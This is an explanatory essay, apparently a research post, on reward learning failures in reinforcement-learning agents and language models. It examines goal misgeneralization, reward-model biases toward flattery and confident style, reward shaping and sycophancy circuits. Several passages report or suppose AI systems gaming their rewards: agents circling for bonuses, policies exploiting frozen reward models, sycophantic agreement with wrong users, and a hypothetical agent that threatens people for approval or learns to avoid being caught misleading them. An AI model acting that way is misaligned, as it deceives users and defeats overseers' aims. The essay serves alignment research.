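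In longer tasks, most algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which updates a state's value using the estimated values of later states. If a later estimate is wrong, repeatedly updating the earlier state copies the error. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Every episode starts at the root and ends with a reward at one of the four tips, so the agent updates the root far more often than any single tip, even though the root's value depends on the values of the tips. The learner also treats some states as alike, so updating one state's value can make another's correct value wrong.

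Kumar and colleagues then trained neural networks on simple problems whose true values they could calculate. They supplied every possible transition between states, so a lack of exploration could not explain any failure. When the states were weighted by how often the current policy visited them, the errors fell quickly and then settled well above zero. When the training data mixed old and new policies, learning was less likely to settle on poor values, but performance sometimes collapsed after coming close to the best possible. For long periods, the error was growing in the states the agent visited most.

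They also proved that in some families of problems, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the network can represent the right values almost perfectly. They proposed giving more weight to experiences whose targets are probably accurate. On several robot tasks, this method's final success rate was 50% higher than a standard algorithm's. Continuing experience therefore does not guarantee that errors are corrected, but it can correct more of them when the training method uses it well.

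### A cue and the thing that cancels it

Some value functions cannot represent the correction. Suppose grain follows a light, except when a tone sounds at the same time. The tone has no other effect, so the right values are 1 for the light alone, 0 for the light with the tone, and 0 for the tone alone.

A value function that simply adds one weight per cue can fit the first two cases by giving the light a weight of 1 and the tone a weight of −1. It then predicts −1 for the tone alone, as if the tone signaled punishment. If it trains equally often on all three cases, the best it can do is a weight of 2/3 for the light and −1/3 for the tone:

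| What the agent observes | True value | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone | 1 | 0.67 |
| Light with tone | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tone alone | 0 | −0.33 |

More training will not improve these estimates. The light with the tone keeps a value of one third, although grain never follows it, because lowering that estimate would make the others less accurate.

Connor and Trappenberg (2013), in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*, found that more flexible learners can make the same mistake if they have little data. They trained several kinds of these learners on 50 examples with four cues: one that predicted reward, one that predicted punishment, one that cancelled the reward, and one that cancelled the punishment. The learners tended to treat the cue that cancelled reward as a sign of punishment. They also gave substantial positive value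 to the cue that only cancelled punishment. An agent with such values might approach something that had never brought it any reward.

Their solution is to predict reward and punishment separately, and to stop either prediction from going below zero. In the example, the predicted reward becomes the light's weight minus the tone's weight, or zero if that difference is negative. This gives exactly 1, 0 and 0. The flexible learners also improved with more examples, so their problem is slow correction rather than a permanent error.

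On an omission schedule, the agent's peck cancels the grain. A value function that adds one weight for the light and another for the peck would underestimate the advantage of waiting, so an agent that chooses partly at random would lose more grain. But the function would still assign waiting the higher value, so it is a poor explanation of the pigeon's pecking.

Byrnes describes an obstacle that is harder to overcome, which the writer Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. Someone who is afraid of spiders may become alarmed as soon as they expect to be alarmed. If a predicted alarm of 0.8 itself produces an alarm of 0.8, the prediction error is zero, and the person does not learn from the encounter that the spider is harmless. This does not happen with grain, because a pigeon's expectation of grain does not produce grain. Byrnes thinks that a reaction like the fear of spiders may persist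 through thousands of encounters, and that changing it may require carefully designed exposure therapy.

### A forest that took a long time to grow back

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues placed an agent that never stops learning in a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. Their formula gives the chance of a new tree on each step as about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

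At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full of trees. For a long time, any improvement at chopping brought more reward, so the agent became good at it and kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained. It cut down every tree in most of its worlds, and its reward then stayed near zero for a long period.

The agent eventually learned to leave the last few trees alone, the forest grew back, and its reward rose again. By the end, it mostly avoided chopping when there were six trees or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the training from other random starting points.

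The recovery was slow partly because the mistake had destroyed the agent's source of feedback. In a bare world, a new tree takes on average a million steps to appear. The agent ran in 256 copies of the world at once, so even if all of them were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth in a bare world to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered.

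*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper, argues that continual learning makes little difference, because an agent's whole past can count as its training and its next action as a test. A commenter objected that the agent had succeeded, because it was a simple learner that had to make the mistake once. The commenter added that a more sophisticated learner might have foreseen the problem.

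Both lessons are compatible with Byrnes's argument. Feedback corrected the agent as long as the forest could grow back. Cutting down the last tree once regrowth was impossible was one of the irreversible actions he describes. Continual learning is a poor safeguard if the first mistake is unacceptable. But the agent's behavior was not Pavlovian misbehavior like the pigeon's, because every tree it chopped earned a point immediately and the loss came later.

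### Correcting a goal without new reward

If a mistake would be irreversible, it would be better to correct the agent's goal before it acts. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They first trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then let it explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses, one that the reward depended on reaching the right-hand end and another that it depended on getting the coin.

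The system could then show a person two images, one typical of each hypothesis, and ask which showed success. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward. The researchers also tested a cautious version that tried to satisfy both hypotheses without asking anyone. They ran each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
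|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Cautious agent with both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Agent that asked a person | 71.7% |

The agent that asked a person sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. The agent that asked still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. One answer was enough only because the algorithm had narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was right. The person's choice was also a kind of feedback, although it took much less effort than rewarding the agent on every new level.

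*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a CoinRun agent that can ask an expert for help when its situation seems unfamiliar. Recognizing such situations is difficult. In the original CoinRun study, whether a coin was present made no detectable difference to the critic's estimates, so an agent like that might not register a misplaced coin as unusual. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many learned functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person when those functions disagree. They warn that an agent may be too cautious if every function has to agree before it can act.

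### The danger of learning the reward too well

Feedback brings an agent's values closer to the reward, which helps only as far as the reward reflects what the agent's designers want. Byrnes sees this as a serious danger in an AI that has one learning process to improve its picture of the world and another to adjust what it wants. The longer both run, the better the agent becomes at finding flaws in the reward. If human approval is part of the reward, for instance, a capable agent might learn to get approval by threatening people.

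He therefore distinguishes two kinds of failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent's motives go wrong because they have not been updated enough, so more feedback is a remedy. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the updates themselves make the motives worse, so more feedback can aggravate the problem.

Byrnes thinks it would be too crude a compromise to simply stop adjusting the agent's desires once they seem good enough, because the agent may learn the wrong lesson first. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the former fits people's reactions more directly. Stopping also preserves whatever the agent wants at the time, and leaves the agent to apply vague ideas such as "human flourishing" to situations that nobody foresaw. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution.

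Agents that learn on the job could face this problem even after careful training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that salespeople often get better at manipulating others. An agent that keeps learning from similar incentives might change in similar ways. In both cases the feedback works as it should, and the learner gets better at earning a badly chosen reward.

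The omission schedule avoids this complication because the reward is the grain itself, and an agent gets the most grain by waiting. The schedule is therefore a good test of whether feedback can correct a response to a cue, separately from whether the reward is the right one.

### An omission experiment for trained agents

Animal researchers already have most of the methods that such a test would need. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an experiment in which a reward arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed a lever, which restarted the 20-second wait. Mice with little training at pressing for reward soon pressed less, while mice with a lot of training kept pressing throughout the hour and got significantly fewer rewards.

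*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes an experiment in which, for seven days, pressing a lever delayed a rat's next food pellet by 60 seconds. Each rat had a control partner that received the same number of pellets at the same rate, but whose lever did nothing. Comparing the two shows how much the delay rule reduces pressing, apart from any effect of getting less food.

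The machine version could use a simple room with two panels. On each trial one panel lights up for a few steps, and the agent can approach it, touch it or stay away. One light always precedes a point and the other never does. The experiment would have three phases:

1. **Pairing.** The point follows the first light whatever the agent does. The researchers record how often each agent touches each panel.
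2. **Omission.** A touch on the first panel now cancels the point. The agent continues to learn for at least 1,000 trials, with its learning rate and exploration unchanged.
3. **Escape.** A third panel lights up at the same time as the first, and touching it has no effect. This shows whether the agent moves its touches to a harmless target, as the pigeons did.

One group should skip the pairing phase and face omission from the start, like the ten pigeons in 1969. Another group should first earn points by touching the panel, with some agents doing this briefly and others for a long time, like the mice. Each agent on the omission schedule needs a partner that gets the same points at the same times, whatever the partner does. Some agents should also be built with a pull towards the light that predicts reward, to confirm that the experiment can detect misbehavior.

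During the pairing phase, an ordinary agent may learn to touch the panel by accident. Until the critic learns to predict the point, training credits the point to whatever the agent has just done. If the agent has just touched the panel, it will touch it more often, even though the touch didn't earn the point. The researchers should therefore analyze the later omission trials separately from the early ones, when an agent may still be losing this habit.

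The researchers should record touches, approaches without a touch, points lost, and the values the agent assigns to the light and each action. An agent would show Pavlovian misbehavior if it still preferred to touch the rewarded panel late in training, even though doing so loses points. With μ = 5, the simple Q-learning agent would lose about 0.7% of the points through random choice alone. The researchers should train at least several dozen agents of each type and report every result.

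| Agents tested | Misbehavior needs a built-in controller | Agents value what accompanied reward | Feedback corrects mistaken values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, omission from the start | No lasting preference for the rewarded panel | Some agents touch it and keep losing points | Any early preference fades |
| Ordinary, first rewarded for touching | Touching fades | Touching may persist, especially after long training | Touching fades, perhaps slowly |
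| Strong built-in pull | Touching persists | Touching persists | No clear prediction, since no value need be wrong |

The first and third views make similar predictions about ordinary agents, so the agents' recorded values matter as well as their behavior. If an ordinary agent kept touching the panel while correctly valuing a touch at zero, that would count against both views. It would mean training had produced something like a second controller by itself.

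Nobody seems to have published this experiment for an ordinary trained agent. The closest result is a simulation by Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. They trained an agent with two neural networks that receive the same observations. One learns a simple default policy, and the other can override it but pays a penalty for departing from it. Leaving out a further penalty that keeps the default simple, the agent maximizes

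expected reward − λ × departure from the default

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent first earned reward by pressing a lever, after which reward came whether it pressed or not. The longer it had trained, the longer it went on pressing. With little training, the default had not yet absorbed the habit, so the agent could change quickly. Disabling the default network reduced the effect of long training.

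This pressing is a habit that had once earned reward, rather than approach to a cue, and under the new rule it no longer lost the agent any reward. But the formula can be used to estimate roughly what would happen under an omission schedule. Suppose the default is to press on 99% of trials, waiting earns 1 point, pressing earns nothing and λ is 0.5. The best compromise is then to press on 93% of trials, even though the agent knows that pressing loses the point. If the default is repeatedly updated to match the agent's behavior, pressing falls to 64%, then 20%, then 3%. If the default never changes, the agent will keep pressing on 93% of trials however much feedback it gets. An entirely learned default that has stopped updating can therefore have much the same effect as a built-in response, although its pull does not grow with the value of the cue, as that of a Pavlovian response does.

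## When a learned reward model supplies the reward

Most of the agents described so far got their reward from a game or a simulated task. Developers of language models usually can't get a reward for qualities like helpfulness this way, so they rely on a reward model. If the reward model gives a high score to a feature that merely accompanied good answers, the policy will learn to produce that feature.

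### How style acquires a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons that record which answer a judge preferred but not why. Any feature more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones can therefore raise the score the model gives an answer.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such features in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the judges chose that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model with no other information about the answers would fit these choices by adding 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

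Training then magnifies the difference. The policy usually receives the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the starting model writes equally good answers with and without lists, equally often. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.64 points multiplies the odds of a list by about 600, so the trained policy uses one 99.8% of the time. The judges chose lists only about two times in three.

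To test whether models rely on such features more than people do, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The model then rewrote the results to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority of these people in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time on vague answers and jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, while language models acting as judges favored them 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

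Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available. In one test, each model scored a wrong answer to a school math problem and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored it higher than the wrong one when it was padded. Several newer models were instead less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

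Confidence and agreement with the user also affected the scores. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In another test, when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Telling the judge what to value does not always prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviors, so its weights are easy to read. The judge was a language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. The researchers also fitted a version that did not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviors, but this constraint can only cover behaviors that someone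 has thought to name.

### A policy that follows its reward

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reward model gives 3 points to an answer that agrees and 2 points to one that corrects the user. A policy that learns to agree is responding to its actual contingency, since agreeing earns more reward. Relative to the designer's aim, this resembles misbehavior, because the policy produces agreement, which often accompanies a good answer, instead of a good answer. But agreeing is not a mistake by the policy's own reward, and the mistaken evaluation is in the reward model.

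The critic that assigned high value to the wall in CoinRun had little influence on where the trained agent went. A reward model has much more influence on behavior, because its scores determine which behavior training strengthens. To imitate an omission schedule, an experimenter would have to cancel the score of every flattering answer and keep training. A policy that kept flattering users for thousands of updates under that rule would be much more like the pigeon that keeps pecking even though each peck cancels its food.

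Policies can be very sensitive to a change in their reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. The strongest setting deducted 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
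|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the policy's answers as intended, but also made them more confident and less accurate. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level. This is probably because hedges take up space and reward models score confident answers highly, although the experiment did not isolate this mechanism.

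A correlation between two features does not guarantee that suppressing one will increase the other. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty nevertheless had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

### Working for a cue

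A rat will press a lever just to turn on a light that has accompanied food, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The rat and the flattering policy both work for a signal that used to accompany something better. The rat isn't misbehaving either, as long as pressing the lever doesn't reduce the food it gets.

If food stops following the light, the light gradually loses its power, as Pavlov's metronome did, and the rat stops pressing. By contrast, an answer that earns 3 points from a frozen reward model at the start of training still earns 3 points at the end, however little it helps anyone.

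Ordinary temporal-difference learning also limits how long a cue can keep attracting an agent. Reaching a high-value state produces a positive error, but leaving it without a reward produces a negative one. A designer who directly rewards the agent for reaching the cue removes this limit, because leaving then brings no negative reward to offset the one already received.

For example, suppose an agent stands between a light and some food. Eating the food earns 1 point and ends the episode. Stepping to the light earns a bonus of 0.2, after which the agent can step back and approach the light again. It can therefore collect the bonus every second step. At a discount of 0.9, this loop is worth

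0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05

This beats the single immediate reward of 1, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever and never eat. With a bonus of 0.18, going back and forth would be worth only 0.95, and the agent would eat. But with a discount factor of 0.95, going back and forth for the original bonus is worth about 2.05. The more weight an agent gives to future rewards, the smaller the bonus that can distract it.

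Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall two cases of this. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the lap.

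### Taking the bonus back

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. A designer can do this without creating a profitable loop by assigning each state a number, its potential Φ, and adding

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Suppose the light has a potential of 0.222 and every other state has a potential of 0. Stepping to the light still pays 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2, but stepping away now costs 0.222.

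| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward | Potential-based reward, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. To the light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2. Away | 0 | −0.222 | −0.2 |
| 3. To the light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| 4. Away | 0 | −0.222 | −0.162 |

Each round trip is now worth exactly zero, while eating is still worth 1, so the agent eats. The same cancellation works for any route. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to

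γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may make a policy optimal that was not optimal under the original rewards, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

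*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions. In the basic form of the theorem, the potential must be a fixed function of the state, the discount must be below 1, and the potential must be bounded in tasks without an end. If episodes end, the usual requirement is that every final state has a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent can keep the last bonus, because no later step takes it back. If touching the light ended the episode and the light had a potential of 1.2, touching it would be worth 1.08, and the agent would again ignore the food.

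Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent that starts with the potentials as its action values. This kind of shaping therefore acts like a mistaken initial value, attracting the agent to the light at first but allowing experience to correct the attraction. A plain bonus changes the reward itself, so experience confirms the attraction.

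But learning can still go badly when shaping preserves the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) includes an example in which the potential rises as the agent gets closer to a goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Because final states have a potential of zero and all other potentials are negative, the agent gets a bonus for dying. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives at most 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards cancel out, so only the task's own reward separates death from success. An agent that has not yet learned much about later rewards could still be drawn to the lava.

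Potential-based shaping also cannot make a biased reward model harmless. Lamparth and colleagues note that when a language model is trained on single answers, as is usual, the shaping term reduces to a constant for each prompt. The prompt is the only state before the end, so every answer gets the same added reward, −Φ(prompt). Extra points for a confident style depend on the answer, so they can change which answer scores highest.

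### Means treated as ends

A reward model can learn to reward cues even when no designer has added a bonus for them, because people often judge behavior by where it is leading. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. A person compares two short clips, one of the robot moving towards the treasure and one of it moving away, and chooses the first. A standard reward model adds up the rewards within each clip. The robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, so a reward for the treasure alone would not explain the choice. To fit that choice, the model has to assign reward to squares near the treasure.

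Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. In their setting, people choose between single steps from the same state, and their choices reflect the immediate reward and the value of the state where the step ends. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it rewards the means to a goal as if they were the goal itself.

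Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that this can do significant harm, even though it rewards an agent for being where people want it to be. In the starting state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave has only a small probability of success. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward, and from there back to the start.

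Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the start is 1% per step. An agent that always moves on averages 102 steps per round. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

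An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. In this example, any learned reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state causes this behavior.

The paper's main theorem describes the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Rescaling the learned reward or adding a constant to it makes no difference. However small β is, the best policy under the learned reward stays in the intermediate state if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the start is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 2% is enough.

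The same values would do no harm if they were used as potentials. In potential-based shaping, an agent that stays in a promising state receives γΦ − Φ on each step, which is slightly negative if Φ is positive. The harm comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for the value of a state it has already reached.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit and the most rewarding states are not. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts. Its reward model might give points for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, an early step in treatment. A cured patient would stop coming, so the system could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by completing the treatment.

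The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is too strict for most real cases. Their best real example is an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there while its learned reward remained high.

The ladder is weaker evidence for their explanation than it may seem. The agent comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), where most experiments used a simulated judge that compared clips by the game's actual score, so its comparisons did not reflect any expectation of later reward. A reward model could also learn to reward the ladder because the agent was often on it shortly before scoring, within the same clip.

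Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to score each clip by the rewards within it plus a separate estimate of the value of its final state. That estimate can then account for the judge's expectations, so the learned reward doesn't have to. But the split between reward and expectation must still be inferred from the choices alone, and in the three-state example even a small mistake would trap the agent.

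### Training against a frozen model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model stops learning. In their usual method, the agent and the reward model learned together, and the judge kept comparing new clips of the agent's play. For this test, they froze the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent had a fully trained reward model from the beginning, but it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where its learned reward kept rising as its game score collapsed. The agent was still learning to earn more of the learned reward, and this made it play the game worse.

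*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an earlier example in *Pong*. When all of the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### When the reward model picks the answer

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Here the reward model's scores directly determine which answer is output, as in an agent with no separate actor.

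Selecting the candidate answer that the reward model scores highest can make a rare feature common. Suppose one answer in ten flatters the user, and the reward model always scores flattering answers highest. The user then sees a flattering answer 34% of the time with four candidates and 99.9% of the time with 64, although the policy has not changed.

Damage from a faulty reward model is also easier to undo in best-of-N selection than after training. In best-of-N selection, once developers repair or remove the reward model, its old errors no longer affect the next choice. A policy trained against a faulty reward model stores the learned behavior in its weights, so replacing the reward model has no effect until developers train the policy again.

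In best-of-N selection, as in the pigeon model of Dayan and colleagues when ω is 1, the consequences of a response don't affect the choice. A real test of persistence would update the evaluator with the results of its choices, such as whether the user's problem was solved, and check whether it kept picking flattering answers that failed.

Tests of best-of-N selection have revealed errors that don't show up in ordinary averages. Lamparth and colleagues examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within a single prompt the correction often went too far. On one set of prompts, the scores of all four newer models ended up negatively correlated with length, and for three the correlation was stronger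 than before. On math problems, the correction lowered one model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

Fein and colleagues had more success by changing the reward model's internal activity. They compared its activity on long and short correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model computed its score. With 64 candidates per prompt, this reduced the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on math problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused some other problem.

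### Refitting the reward model on new answers

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether it will still be reliable after training changes the policy. This is true even of demanding tests, such as those in *BiasReducer* (2026), which include pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even knowing the true quality of every answer in the set is not enough. They construct four cases that differ only in the policy that training starts from, with the same reward model, correction and test results. In the first case the correction works, in the second it works but strengthens a different bias, in the third it makes the policy worse by strengthening a different bias, and in the fourth it overcorrects. To distinguish these cases, developers have to look at what the policy writes after training or selection. Lamparth and colleagues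 reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to tell the cases apart.

Researchers can also use the trained policy's answers to repair the reward model. If the policy has learned to exploit a feature, its new answers will often contain that feature, and new comparisons can show that the feature does not improve them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a judge compared them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it. They used a much larger reward model as the judge instead of people, so they could measure how far the learned score departed from the judge's.

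In the first round, a policy that moved too far from its starting point collapsed, and the judge's scores became negative. After further rounds, the learned scores followed the judge's much more closely, and policies that moved just as far still got positive scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

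Refitting can correct the reward model only where the judge does not share its errors. If the judge also favors flattery, new comparisons will train the reward model to reward it. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges would probably make this worse, since they favored flattering answers far more often than people did. Wolf and colleagues could not detect such a problem, because their simulated judge defined what counted as a good answer.

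A better reward model also did not always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the latest policy, it exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been refitted on new answers. The most reliable approach was to discard the trained policy after each round and start again from the original one.

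This failure seems closer to the pigeon's in that the policy persisted in bad behavior while still learning. But Wolf and colleagues say the policy failed because, after so much training, it no longer produced enough different answers to find better ones. If so, it was more like an agent that never retries an undervalued lever than like the pigeon, which regularly waits, gets its grain and then pecks again. The judge's low scores also don't show that the policy was losing its own reward, which still came from the refitted reward model.

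## Whether cues override payoffs in language models

A language model in ordinary use has no critic. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, which doesn't require estimating future reward. Its weights usually stay fixed too, so a failed answer doesn't affect the model after the conversation ends.

Some training methods also do without a critic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one, and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely relative to the other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as 0.75 better than expected and each wrong one as 0.25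 worse. An actor-critic method would instead get the expected reward from a learned value function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that even the reward model is optional when a program can check the answers, as in math and coding.

The value of the lit key in Dayan and colleagues' equation therefore has no obvious counterpart in these models, but other mechanisms could play a similar role. The weights might link a piece of text directly to a response, so that the response follows the text whether or not it is rewarded. A model might also have learned what its training rewards and use that information to choose. If a response stopped being rewarded, a direct link would keep producing it, while a model using accurate information about reward would stop.

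### Hints that displace a correct answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied what may be the direct link. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option. The cue was either a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example showing the same question with the wrong label. When chat-trained models had answered correctly without the cue, they switched to the cued option in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of cue.

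To find out which parts of the model carried the cue's effect, the researchers tested attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. They ran each question with and without the cue, then replaced a head's output on the cued prompt with its output on the uncued one. If the model went back to the correct answer, that head had helped carry the effect.

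In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while replacing those of eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads were largely the same for all four types of cue. In two models, heads chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that type caused. A fake earlier answer and an irrelevant fact seem to have little in common as arguments, so this overlap suggests that the models respond simply to the prompt pointing to an option.

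The result is not universal. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was spread over more heads. When models wrote free-form answers, these heads contributed only modestly to agreement with the user.

### A habit that began before reward

Gupta and colleagues found that the heads were already present in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and most base models followed the cues when the questions appeared as plain text. This suggests that the behavior doesn't originate in training with human approval, although reward models can learn to favor agreement. Copying a base model's query and output weights for these heads into its chat-trained version made almost no difference to the behavior, which suggests that later training hadn't built it into those weights.

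Earlier comparisons may have missed this because they tested both models in chat format. Most base models rarely answer questions correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, later training lowered the rate of switching in four of six models.

Later training does make the habit of following cues appear in chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering questions, none of which contained cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as a version that other developers had trained on 939,000 examples. Without any training, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of switching from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. The same texts had no such effect without the chat roles.

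Pretraining resembles a Pavlovian procedure in one respect, because the next word in the training text comes whatever the model predicted, but that word is not a reward. A pigeon pecks at a light because the light predicts grain, which the pigeon wants for other reasons, and the peck is a further response beyond the prediction. In pretraining, a language model's only response is its prediction, so if people who write "the answer is B" usually go on to treat B as the answer, a model that gives B a higher probability is just predicting their text well.

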